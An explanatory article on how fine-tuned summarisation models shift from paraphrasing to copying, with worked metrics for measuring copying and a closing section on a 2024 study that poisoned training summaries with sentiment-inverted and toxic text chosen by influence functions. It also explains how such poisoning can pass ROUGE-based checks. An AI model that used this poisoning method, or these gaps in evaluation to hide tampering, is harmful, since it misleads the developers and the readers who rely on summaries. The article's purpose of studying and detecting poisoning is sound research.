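# How fine-tuned summarisation models shift from paraphrasing to copying

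## How a summarisation model comes to paraphrase or copy

Automatic summarisation condenses a text while keeping its main information. An extractive summary consists of sentences or phrases copied from the source. An abstractive summary puts the source's content into new wording and may paraphrase, merge or condense it. Developers usually want modern summarisation models to write abstractively, but these models often copy, and how much they copy depends heavily on their training.

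Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, altered some training examples so that models would invert the sentiment of a text or add toxic content. The models also began to copy more, which is puzzling given how summarisation models come to copy.

Take this short invented passage:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge to lorries. In March, engineers had found cracks in two of its supports. Lorries can return in the autumn, once a £2 million repair is complete.

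An extractive summary might repeat the first sentence: "The council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge to lorries." An abstractive one might read: "Cracked supports have shut Mill Street bridge to lorries until autumn." The abstractive version is a word shorter and draws on all three sentences. It is also riskier, because it implies that the cracks caused the closure. This is a sensible inference, but the passage never states it, and the copied sentence doesn't depend on it. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes extraction as the easier approach because copying large chunks of source text preserves their grammar and accuracy.

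### Writing and training, token by token

A summarisation model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the source document and whatever it has written so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure picks one, adds it to the summary, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole summary *s* for a document *D* is the product of the probabilities at each step:

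$$p_\theta(s \mid D) = \prod_{t=1}^{|s|} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}, D)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *s*<sub><*t*</sub> for the tokens before position *t*.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one task. For summarisation each example pairs a document with a reference summary, often one that a journalist or editor wrote. The loss for one pair, as Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, write it, is

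$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}, D)$$

The cross-entropy loss is higher when the model gives the reference summary's tokens lower probabilities. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, while one given 0.05 adds about 3.0. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, which makes the reference summary's tokens more probable.

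The formula has no term for copying or paraphrasing. But when the reference repeats a sentence from the source, each correct token is the one that comes next in the source, so a model can predict it by finding its place in the document and copying the next token. Updates then strengthen whatever in the network does this. When the reference paraphrases, copying the next token gives the wrong answer, and the same loss discourages it.

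One difference between training and use matters for copying. In training, the earlier tokens *s*<sub><*t*</sub> come from the reference summary, even if the model's own guesses were poor, whereas in use there is no reference and the model continues from its own output.

### Picking an output from the probabilities

The summary depends on the decoding method as well as the model's token probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial summaries at once and discards the lowest-scoring ones as it goes. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes beam search as a compromise between greedy search and an exact search over all possible summaries.

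Suppose a summary could open with "Engineers" (probability 0.5) or "The" (0.4). The most likely next token has probability 0.4 after "Engineers" and 0.9 after "The". Greedy decoding picks "Engineers" and produces a two-token sequence with probability 0.20. Beam search with two beams keeps both openings and finds the sequence starting with "The", which has probability 0.36.

Copied sentences often have this second, back-loaded profile. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured the entropy of each token choice in BART and PEGASUS, two pretrained models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries. Entropy is low when the model gives most of the probability to a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability over many. It was high at the start of a sentence and then dropped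 quickly, which suggests that most of the uncertainty was about which sentence to copy. Beam search would probably favour such sequences.

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The usual variant is nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed it because beam search tends to produce bland or repetitive text in open-ended writing.

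The choice of decoding procedure matters quite a lot for summaries. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran all three procedures on the same BART models and scored the output for faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what a summary says. On CNN/DailyMail, one automatic faithfulness score was 84 for beam search, 70 for greedy decoding and 54 for nucleus sampling. In a further test on 200 articles, which included decoding methods they had designed, the more faithful outputs tended to be more extractive. Anyone who wants to show that training changed a model's copying therefore has to keep the decoding fixed, because a change in decoding may otherwise be responsible.

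### Copying with and without a switch

Some earlier models had a dedicated part for copying. The best known is the pointer-generator network, which See and colleagues introduced in 2017. At each step it computes two distributions, one over a fixed vocabulary and one over the words of the source, and blends them:

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1 - g)\,C(w)$$

Here *V*(*w*) is the probability of the word *w* in the vocabulary distribution, and *C*(*w*) is its probability in the source distribution. *g* is a soft switch between 0 and 1. When *g* is near 1, the network generates a word from its vocabulary, and when it is near 0, the network copies one from the source. The network learns to set *g* from the same cross-entropy loss that trains the rest of the network.

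The switch makes copying easy to observe. When See and colleagues trained the network on CNN/DailyMail, the average value of *g* rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, so by the end of training the network was generating about half the time. At test time the average was only 0.17, so it mostly copied. They attribute the gap to the network having word-by-word guidance from a human summary in training but not at test time. One plausible explanation is that copying makes further copying more likely, since once the network has copied half a sentence, the rest of that sentence is the obvious continuation.

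The resulting summaries contained whole article sentences 35% of the time, against 1.3% for the human references. Balachandran, Pagnoni and colleagues (2020), in *StructSum*, rebuilt the network, let it read more of each article and found even more copying. Whole sentences copied from the article made up 51.7% of its output. The average copied run was 16.6 words long, compared with 5.1 in the references, and only 6.1% of three-word sequences were novel, meaning absent from the source. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, found that when the switch was weighted most heavily towards generating (above 0.95), the token was a sentence-ending punctuation mark 92% of the time. Full stops made up 5% of all tokens but 22% of the total weight on generating.

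The newer models used in the poisoning experiments have no such switch. BART, T5 and PEGASUS are encoder-decoder Transformers. One half of the network encodes the document, and the other uses that encoding to generate the summary. Xu and colleagues point out that BART and PEGASUS lack any explicit copy operation. T5 lacks one too, and uses the same loss function and decoding procedure for every task, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). A decoder-only language model, such as LLaMA or Mistral, is simpler still, taking the document as the opening of a text and generating the summary as its continuation.

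These models can still copy, and they learn to do so partly in pretraining. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained their model to restore documents after they had blanked out stretches of text and shuffled the sentences, so most of the correct output was already in the input. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed important sentences from a document and trained their model to produce them, but for the large version they left 20% of the chosen sentences in place to encourage copying.

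Fine-tuning then determines how much of this ability shows. Xu and colleagues compared versions of BART and PEGASUS fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail with versions fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with highly abstractive one-sentence summaries. The CNN/DailyMail versions mostly copied stretches of the article with minor cuts, while the XSum versions combined and paraphrased parts of it. Wilber and colleagues found the same difference in the pointer-generator network, which on XSum copied almost nothing except names and quotations. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as summary length, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of how abstractive the summaries are. Still, the results strongly suggest that copying is a learned behaviour that further training can strengthen or weaken.

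### What ROUGE does not register

Researchers have mostly judged summaries by ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of scores introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) that compare a model's summary with a human reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The scores run from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply them by 100. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) still calls ROUGE the most widely adopted measure of summary quality, and *LLM-ReSum* (2026) says the shortcomings of such measures are especially pronounced for abstractive summaries.

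For example, suppose the reference summary for the bridge passage is "The council has closed Mill Street bridge to lorries because of cracks." The copied sentence shares seven words with it and the paraphrase shares five. The ROUGE-1 score is 0.58 for the copy and 0.43 for the paraphrase, when it balances the share of the reference's words that a summary recovers against the share of the summary's own words that match. But only the paraphrase mentions the cracks, which are the reference's main point besides the closure. If the program counts only exact matches, the paraphrase gets no credit for "cracked" because the reference has "cracks".

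See and colleagues give a more extreme example from real data, in which "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" is a fair summary of an article about people-smuggling but scores zero against the reference. A summary can be phrased well in many ways, but there is usually only one reference to match, so keeping the article's phrasing is safer. In their tests, a baseline that printed the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, higher than their best network, which scored 39.5.

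That baseline does well partly because journalists put the most important information first. Models learn this pattern and tend to draw on the opening sentences of their source, a tendency called lead bias. Lead bias differs from copying, since a model can paraphrase the opening of an article or copy from its end, but the two tend to occur together in news data.

ROUGE can also change little when copying changes a lot. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) changed only the beam search of a trained pointer-generator network, penalising summaries that copied too much. The share of 25-word sequences copied from the article fell from 28.7% to 3.9%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 36.2. Balachandran and colleagues changed the network itself and cut whole-sentence copying from 51.7% to 21.7%, while ROUGE-1 rose slightly,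 from 39.1 to 39.6. Reversing either change would make a model copy far more with little change in its ROUGE scores.

Copying is hardest to detect with ROUGE on datasets whose references already resemble their sources. On XSum, where the references stay far from the source's wording, Lewis and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 16.3 for the first three sentences of the source and 45.1 for BART. A model that switched to copying opening sentences there would show an obvious drop in ROUGE.

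### Poisoning, and why a shift to copying matters

Data poisoning means altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. In summarisation, the attacker typically leaves the document unchanged and rewrites its reference summary. Training with cross-entropy loss then makes the rewritten summary more probable, just as it would an unaltered one. Fine-tuning is an attractive target because its datasets are small, so each example has more influence on the model.

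A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The poisoning that Thota and Nilizadeh study uses no trigger, so its effects appear on ordinary documents. This should make it easier to detect, provided that someone measures the properties it changes. Thota and Nilizadeh warn that such poisoning can change a summary's sentiment, accuracy or degree of abstraction while ROUGE scores stay about the same.

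The most obvious loss when a summariser starts to copy is synthesis, because long copied sentences leave room for fewer parts of the source. The pointer-generator network rebuilt by Balachandran and colleagues took text from 12.1% of an article's sentences, while their less copy-prone model took text from 24.0% at nearly the same summary length. This loss removes most of a summary's value for a reader who wants several reports merged into one account.

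Copying also reproduces the source's exact wording, which may be confidential or protected by copyright. A summary that copies from a confidential interview can leak the speaker's exact words as well as the substance that a paraphrase might reveal. Copyright generally protects wording rather than facts, so a publisher has more reason to object to a tool that reprints its sentences than to one that restates the news.

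A rise in copying might be a sign of tampering. If poisoning aimed at sentiment or toxicity also makes a model more extractive, a check for copied text could detect tampering that ROUGE would miss. Copying is weak evidence by itself, since the pointer-generator network copied half its sentences without any attack. Comparing a suspect model with the same model fine-tuned on clean data, using the same decoding, would be more informative.

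## Finding copied spans and measuring how much a summary copies

Measuring copying requires comparing a summary with its source, whereas ROUGE compares it with a human-written reference. Several methods can measure copying, and they can give different results for the same sentence. The invented example below is short enough to check by hand.

- Source: "The council approved the new bridge on Monday after a long debate."
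- Summary A: "The council approved the new bridge on Monday after a long debate."
- Summary B: "The council never approved the new bridge on Monday after a long debate."
- Summary C: "After lengthy discussion, councillors backed plans for a crossing."

Summary A repeats the source. Summary B copies every word of the source but adds one word that reverses its meaning. Summary C gives the source's main point almost entirely in new words.

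### Matching a summary against its source

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *NEWSROOM*, devised a matching procedure to compare 1.3 million news summaries from 38 publishers, and later work on summarisation adopted it. The procedure looks for copied spans, which are runs of consecutive words that appear in both texts. It goes through the summary from left to right:

1. Take the first summary word that the procedure has not yet dealt with, and find the places in the source where the same word occurs.
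2. From each of those places, compare the two texts word by word until they differ, and note how long the match lasted.
3. Keep the longest match as a copied span. If the word does not occur in the source at all, mark it as new.
4. Move to the next summary word after the span, or after the new word, and start again.

In Summary B, the first word, "the", occurs twice in the source. The match from the first occurrence is two words long, "the council", because the summary continues with "never" and the source with "approved". The match from the second is only one word long, because the next word in the source is "new". The procedure keeps the longer match, marks "never" as not copied, and moves on to "approved", where the match runs for ten words to the end of the sentence. Summary B therefore has two copied spans, of two and ten words.

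The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the longest match at each point and never revises an earlier match. This can split a summary in an awkward place. Suppose the first two words of a five-word summary occur together in one part of the source, and the last four occur together in another. The procedure takes the first two words as one span and the remaining three as another, although a single word followed by a four-word span would describe the copying better.

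The paper's description of the method also conflicts with its pseudocode, so anyone who programs the method has to choose between them. Under the description, single words can count as copied, but in the pseudocode a new match replaces the best one so far only if it is at least two words longer. Since the search starts from a best match of length zero, a program that followed the pseudocode literally would never record a one-word match. It would find nothing copied in Summary C, whereas following the description gives two spans, "after" and "a". Two teams could therefore report different figures for the same summaries even if neither made a coding mistake.

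### Coverage and density

Grusky and colleagues turn the list of spans into two numbers. Write |*S*| for the number of words in the summary, *F* for the set of copied spans and |*f*| for the number of words in a span *f*. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied spans. Density is the average length of the copied span that each summary word belongs to, counting words outside copied spans as zero. The density formula squares each span's length because a ten-word span contributes its length once for each of its ten words.

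Summary A is a single span of 12 words, so its coverage is 1 and its density is 144/12 = 12. Summary B has a coverage of 12/13, or 0.92, and a density of (4 + 100)/13 = 8. For Summary C both numbers are 2/9, or 0.22, because each of its two spans is one word long and 1 squared is 1.

One inserted word has cut the density by a third, from 12 to 8. The size of the drop depends on where the word is inserted. If Summary B had instead said the council approved the new bridge "only" on Monday, the extra word would have split the sentence into two spans of six words, and the density would have been 72/13, or about 5.5. The greedy procedure can also understate density, but it never overstates it. In the five-word case above, the greedy split gives a density of 2.6, while the better split gives 3.4.

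Coverage does not depend on word order. "After a long debate on Monday the council approved the new bridge" uses only words from the source, so its coverage is 1, the same as Summary A's. Its density is 4.7, because its copied spans are four, two and six words long. Grusky and colleagues point out that someone can rearrange an article's words to express ideas that the article does not contain.

If single words count as copied spans, coverage is the share of the summary's words that occur anywhere in the source. Words such as "the" and "on" occur in nearly every article, so even a summary that copies no phrases will have fairly high coverage. Grusky and colleagues found some evidence of this when they joined the copied spans in each human-written summary and scored the result against the full summary. The ROUGE-1 score was 99 out of 100 for the news summaries they had classed as extractive,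 and still 73 for those they had classed as abstractive. A model that used more of the source's vocabulary would raise its coverage even if it copied no phrases, so density is the better guide to whether a model copies sentences.

A few summaries that copy long passages can sharply raise the average density. If 95 summaries have a density of 2 and five have a density of 40, the average is 3.9, nearly double what it would be without the five. A high average can mean that a model copies somewhat more in every summary, or that it occasionally reprints a whole paragraph. The median and the spread of the scores distinguish these cases.

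### Counting new phrases and whole sentences

The novel n-gram rate is the share of a summary's n-grams, or sequences of *n* consecutive words, that do not occur in the source. Summary A has no new n-grams. Three of Summary B's 11 three-word sequences are new because they contain "never", so its rate for *n* = 3 is 27%. All seven of Summary C's three-word sequences are new, although two of its nine single words are not.

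Single-word overlap mostly measures whether the summary shares the source's vocabulary, so detecting sustained copying requires a larger *n*. *On Extractive and Abstractive Neural Document Summarization with Transformer Language Models* (2019) measured overlap for sequences of up to 25 words. More than 10% of the 20-word sequences written by a model with a copying mechanism also appeared in the article, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. When *n* is large, though, changing a single word can make many sequences new, up to *n* of them. Short summaries also contain few long sequences, and Summary B is too short to contain any 20-word sequences.

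A high rate of new phrases isn't necessarily good, because a made-up name counts as novel just as a skilful paraphrase does. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) introduced a toolkit that computes coverage, density and novel n-grams alongside ROUGE and other scores, and compared these measures with expert ratings of 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.65 between density and factual consistency and −0.57 between the novel three-word rate and factual consistency. Models that copied more therefore tended to be rated as more factually consistent. This need not hold for any particular sentence, since Summary B has a density of 8 but is false.

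The simplest measure is the whole-sentence copying rate, the share of summary sentences that occur in full in the source. It is easy to explain, and sentences rarely match by accident unless they are very short. Summary A scores 100% and the other two score zero, so a sentence with one added word is treated the same as a complete rewrite. The measure would also miss much of the copying that Xu and colleagues saw in BART and PEGASUS, which often trimmed a sentence slightly before reusing it.

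### Copying with small changes

A longest common subsequence allows for such edits. It is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps permitted. For Summary B it contains all 12 words of the source, since "never" is treated as a gap, and dividing by the summary's length gives 0.92. For Summary C the subsequence is "after … a", which gives 0.22.

This measure works less well on longer texts. An 800-word article contains so many instances of "the", "of" and "in" that a program can build a long subsequence from words scattered across it. The score also drops sharply when a summary copies two passages but swaps their order, because the subsequence must follow the order of the article.

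A newer measure, near-verbatim recall, lies between the strict span and the loose subsequence. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, use a version of it to detect language models reproducing their training data. Their program finds the blocks of words that the two texts share, joins blocks separated by small gaps and drops the short ones. It then repeats both steps with larger thresholds and reports the share of the output's words in the remaining blocks. The thresholds grow with the length of the output. For an output of 100 words, the first pass joins blocks at most two words apart and drops those shorter than 15 words, and the second joins blocks at most eight words apart and drops those shorter than 35.

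Applied to summaries, this would join the two spans of Summary B into one near-copy and discard the two stray words of Summary C, which is close to how a person would describe them. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and a reader can't recalculate the result as easily as coverage or density.

### The sentence-similarity score

All the measures so far compare words. The sentence-similarity score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to sentences so that related sentences get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how closely they point in the same direction, and is 1 when the directions are identical. For a summary with sentences *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*m*</sub> and a source with sentences *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, the score is

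$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,\cos\big(e(s_j),\,e(d_i)\big)$$

where *e* stands for the embedding. In words, the program finds the source sentence most similar to each summary sentence, and averages those best similarities. Both of the poisoning experiments by Thota and Nilizadeh relied on this score, and they read a higher value as a sign of copying.

A copied sentence scores 1, since identical sentences have identical embeddings, but a high score is much weaker evidence of copying. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Nine embedding models put their similarity between 0.82 and 0.95. The longest run of words the two sentences share is "polar bear", and if the second were a summary of the first, its density would be just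 0.9. A model that paraphrased every sentence this closely would get a high similarity score without copying three words in a row.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found the same with rewritten instructions for an AI agent system. Fifteen faithful rewrites had similarity scores between 0.87 and 0.99, even though their word overlap with the originals ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. Word overlap here is the number of distinct shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two texts.

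Small changes that reverse the meaning barely lower the similarity score. In Frias's tests, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness had a similarity of 0.96 to an instruction to administer it. Across 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, the similarity never fell below 0.83. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that are identical except that one has "may be" and the other has "may very well be". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one was negated. Eight of the nine models rated a negated version of Cao's polar bear sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equal. That example is worse than average. Among the sentence pairs that people had judged most alike, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time.

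So the score barely distinguishes Summary A from Summary B. Density and the whole-sentence rate do distinguish them, but none of the three shows that Summary B is false. Detecting that requires a separate check of whether the source supports the summary. This matters for an attack that inverts sentiment, because a poisoned model could copy a sentence, flip one word and still score near 1.

The similarity score has some merit. Frias also built a balanced set of sentence pairs in which wording and meaning varied independently, and tested nine embedding set-ups on it. All nine separated pairs with high word overlap from those with low overlap almost perfectly. So if two models convey the same content, the one that stays closer to the source's wording should score higher. The strongest set-ups also distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words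 with the original. The set had only ten pairs for each combination, but the results suggest that the score responds to both wording and meaning. A rise in the score could therefore come from more copying or from closer paraphrasing.

Similarity between summary sentences and individual source sentences may rise merely because a model stops combining sentences. A summary sentence that merges three source sentences resembles each of them only in part, while one that paraphrases a single sentence can resemble it closely. This change would not be copying, though it would make the summaries less abstractive in one sense, since merging is part of abstraction.

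Similarity scores from different embedding models are also not comparable. Cao looked at sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity. Most embedding models gave these pairs scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and one family of models gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.8 might therefore indicate a close match under one model and barely related sentences under another.

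The measures give these results for the bridge example:

| Measure | Summary A (repeats the source) | Summary B (inserts "never") | Summary C (new wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Density | 12 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Novel single words | 0% | 8% | 78% |
| Novel two-word sequences | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Novel three-word sequences | 0% | 27% | 100% |
| Whole-sentence copying rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
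| Longest common subsequence, as a share of the summary | 1 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Sentence-similarity score | 1 | Probably close to 1 | Varies with the embedding model, and can be high |

### Choices that change the numbers

The figures in the table ignore capital letters and punctuation. If capitals counted, "After" in Summary C would no longer match "after" in the source, and its coverage would halve to 1/9. If full stops counted as words, Summary A would have a density of 13 and Summary B a density of 8.9. Splitting text into a language model's tokens has a larger effect, because tokens are often parts of words. "Councillors" might begin with a token for "council", which would match the source. A span also has more tokens than words, so a limit of 20 tokens is looser than a limit of 20 words. Any of these conventions is acceptable, as long as the same one applies to every model in a comparison.

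A minimum span length removes matches that arise by chance. Ignoring spans shorter than three words lowers Summary C's coverage to zero and Summary B's from 0.92 to 0.77. Summary B's density falls only from 8 to 7.7, because short spans contribute little to it.

The larger the source, the longer a chance match can be. Barmina and colleagues took sentences that did not appear in full in the training data of the models they studied, and searched that data for the longest part of each sentence that did. The sentences averaged only 11 to 15 tokens, yet the longest match averaged between 6.5 and 8. The training data held billions or trillions of tokens, so chance matches with a single article should be far shorter. An easy way to measure their length is to match each summary against an unrelated article about as long as its source.

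A summary has to copy the names of people and places, and any quotations, exactly. According to Wilber and colleagues, the pointer-generator network trained on XSum copied almost nothing else, which few people would call a fault. Setting a minimum span length excludes most names but not long titles or quotations. An evaluator can mask these before matching, or report the results with and without them. Either step matters most when comparing different kinds of document, since a court report may contain more quotations than a weather report. When two models summarise the same documents, names and quotations affect the results for both, although one model may still quote more.

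When a summary has several source documents, the usual approach is to join them into one text. Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) calculated coverage and density this way for *Multi-News*, a dataset of news summaries with two to ten source articles each. Joining can create a false span that runs from the end of one article into the start of the next. Inserting a marker that cannot occur in a summary between the articles prevents this.

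It also makes the source longer, which gives common words more chances to match. Fabbri and colleagues also examined TAC 2011, whose sources averaged about 4,700 words in total, compared with 2,100 for Multi-News. The TAC summaries contained slightly fewer new words, 16.7% against 17.8%, but more new three-word sequences, 83% against 76%. Ranking the two collections by single words alone would therefore give the wrong order for phrase copying, probably in part because the TAC sources are longer.

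Density also depends on summary length, because it can never exceed the number of words in the summary. A summary that consists of one copied 12-word sentence has a density of 12. If the model also copies the next sentence, again 12 words long, the two count as a single 24-word span and the density doubles, even though both summaries are entirely copied. Ending every span at a sentence boundary removes this effect. Otherwise, a suspect model may have a higher density than a clean one only because it writes longer summaries. The novel n-gram rate is less sensitive to length, so it is a good measure to use alongside density.

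### Searching very long sources

Plain matching is fast enough for ordinary articles. The average CNN/DailyMail article has about 810 words and its summary 56, so comparing every summary word with every article word takes around 45,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Searching a book, a large archive or a training set requires an index. Training sets are worth searching because a summary can include a sentence the model memorised during training, and the measures above would count that sentence as new if it isn't in the source article.

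The usual index is a suffix array. A suffix of a text is everything from a given position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, illustrates it with the word "banana", followed by an end sign that sorts before any letter. The suffixes in order are the end sign, "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", and the array is 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, counting positions from zero. Every phrase in a text is the beginning of some suffix, so a program can find it by halving the remaining range of the array at each step. The search time therefore grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

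*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used such an index to match a model's answers against its entire training data of 4.6 trillion tokens. For each position in the answer, the program looks up all the text from there to the end. The data will rarely contain all of this text, but the longest match from that position must be with one of the two entries on either side of where the text would fall in the sorted list, so one lookup is enough. The program then discards every span that lies inside another. Answers averaging 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

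Unlike in the procedure of Grusky and colleagues, the remaining spans may overlap. In the five-word case above, the program would find both the two-word span and the four-word one. This helps locate copied text, but using overlapping spans in the density formula would count some words twice.

OLMoTrace also limits the spans it displays to those made of the rarest words, to keep the display readable. Liu and colleagues found that this led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest spans. It would be unhelpful for judging summaries, because the rarest words in a summary are often names, which the summary had to copy anyway.

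Barmina and colleagues released an open version called SimpleTrace in 2026. It processes large batches of output and is about 19 times as fast on a 52-terabyte index. SimpleTrace joins overlapping spans only if the combined text occurs in the data, whereas OLMoTrace joins them without this check and can display a span that no document contains.

Other recent tools look for text that is similar but not identical. *SoftMatcha* (2025) searches for a phrase but accepts, in place of each word, any word whose embedding is close enough, as long as the order is the same. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) combines this idea with a suffix array to search trillions of tokens, and can also handle added and missing words. Such a tool could catch a model that copies a sentence and swaps in a few synonyms. But if the threshold for "close enough" is too loose, it might match "after lengthy discussion" in Summary C with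 "after a long debate", and so count paraphrases as copies, as the sentence-similarity score does.

### A test for a shift towards copying

A suspect model and the clean model it is compared with should start from the same pretrained model and be fine-tuned in the same way, except that the suspect model gets the altered examples and the clean one gets the originals. Both then summarise the same documents, none of which appeared in the training data. It also helps to score the human reference summaries for those documents, because they show how much copying the task calls for.

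Keeping the decoding fixed means also fixing minor settings such as the minimum length and the number of beams. Sharma, Paretkar and Sharma (2024) ran their models with several combinations of settings in *Synthesizing Scientific Summaries* and found that some made the output more abstractive than human-written summaries.

At least one of the measures should depend on exact matches. Density and the novel three-word rate work well together, and the whole-sentence rate is worth adding because readers can understand it without explanation. If density rises while the novel three-word rate falls, the model is reusing longer stretches of its sources. If only the similarity score rises, closer paraphrasing is the more likely explanation. The evaluator should choose the measures and the minimum span length before seeing the results, since trying enough combinations will eventually produce a difference.

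For each document, the program subtracts the clean model's density from the suspect model's, then averages the differences across documents. This pairing removes much of the variation between documents, such as the number of quotations in them. A bootstrap then shows how precise the average is. The program draws the same number of documents at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. Barmina and colleagues do this 10,000 times when they compare models on shared prompts, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They treat a difference as significant if that range excludes zero. An average rise of 1.5 words with a range from 0.9 to 2.1 would be good evidence of a shift, but the same rise with a range from −0.3 to 3.3 would be consistent with no change.

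If decoding involves random sampling, each model should generate several summaries per document. The bootstrap should then resample whole documents, each with all its summaries, because summaries of the same document are not independent. Barmina and colleagues do this with their prompts.

Even a narrow range covers only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of documents. Fine-tuning is also partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical clean data may copy to different degrees. By comparing one clean model with one poisoned model, an evaluator can show that the two differ, but not that the poison caused the difference. To show that, the evaluator needs several fine-tuning runs of each kind and a gap between the two groups that is clearly larger than the differences within them.

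## Poisoning with inverted and toxic summaries, 2024

In their 2024 experiment, Thota and Nilizadeh compared clean and poisoned versions of BART-Large, T5-Small and PEGASUS-Large. They used Multi-News and Multi-XScience, two datasets in which each summary covers several documents. Multi-XScience is a collection of scientific papers, which they cut down to two or three abstracts per input. They drew 2,000 random examples for fine-tuning and 2,000 for testing from each dataset.

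Thota and Nilizadeh consider an attacker who publishes a legitimate-looking dataset and waits for developers to train on it. They altered between 50 and 1,000 of the 2,000 training summaries (2.5% to 50%) and left the source documents unchanged.

GPT-3.5 wrote the inverted summaries, following an instruction to reverse the sentiment but keep the sentences intact. In Thota and Nilizadeh's example, about American job figures, the inverted summary changes "dropped" to "increased" in describing the unemployment rate's move to 8.2%, and changes a blog's verdict from "Bad number" to "Good number". Most of the other words are the same. The toxic version opens with the original sentences and ends with abuse aimed at women and minorities. The toxic summaries averaged 0.68 on an automatic detector that scores toxicity from 0 to 1.

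Neither alteration obviously teaches a model to copy. The instruction to GPT-3.5 mentions only one paragraph, so GPT-3.5 was presumably given the summary without the source articles and could not copy from them. The original Multi-News summaries are also mostly in new wording, and flipping a few words would, if anything, make them less like their sources.

### Choosing which summaries to alter

Thota and Nilizadeh chose the summaries by influence, an estimate of how much one training example changes a model's loss on other examples. The direct way to measure this is to train the model again without the example, but doing so for every example would take 2,000 further training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from one trained model. It asks how the parameters *θ* would move if a training example *z* had slightly more weight, *ε*, in the training loss, and what that movement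 would do to the loss *L* on a test example:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z) \qquad\qquad I(z_{\text{test}}, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest, so training on *z* moves the parameters the opposite way. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the negative gradient by the inverse of *H* gives the change in the parameters when *z* gets more weight. The parameters move only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a larger move would raise the loss on the other examples, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying this change by the test example's gradient gives the change in its loss. A negative influence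 means that more weight on *z* would lower the test loss.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the training example's gradient is 2 and the test example's is 3. The influence is −(3 × 2)/4 = −1.5 if the curvature is 4, and −12 if the curvature is 0.5. Removing the training example from a set of 2,000 corresponds to an *ε* of −1/2,000, so the test loss would rise by about 0.00075 in the first case and 0.006 in the second.

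The Hessian of a real model is far too large to compute. For a model with 100 million parameters, it has 10<sup>16</sup> entries, which would fill about 40,000 terabytes at four bytes each. The usual substitute for the Hessian, built from the examples' gradients, has no inverse when the model has more parameters than training examples. The standard remedies are to add a small constant along the matrix's diagonal and to treat each layer of the network separately.

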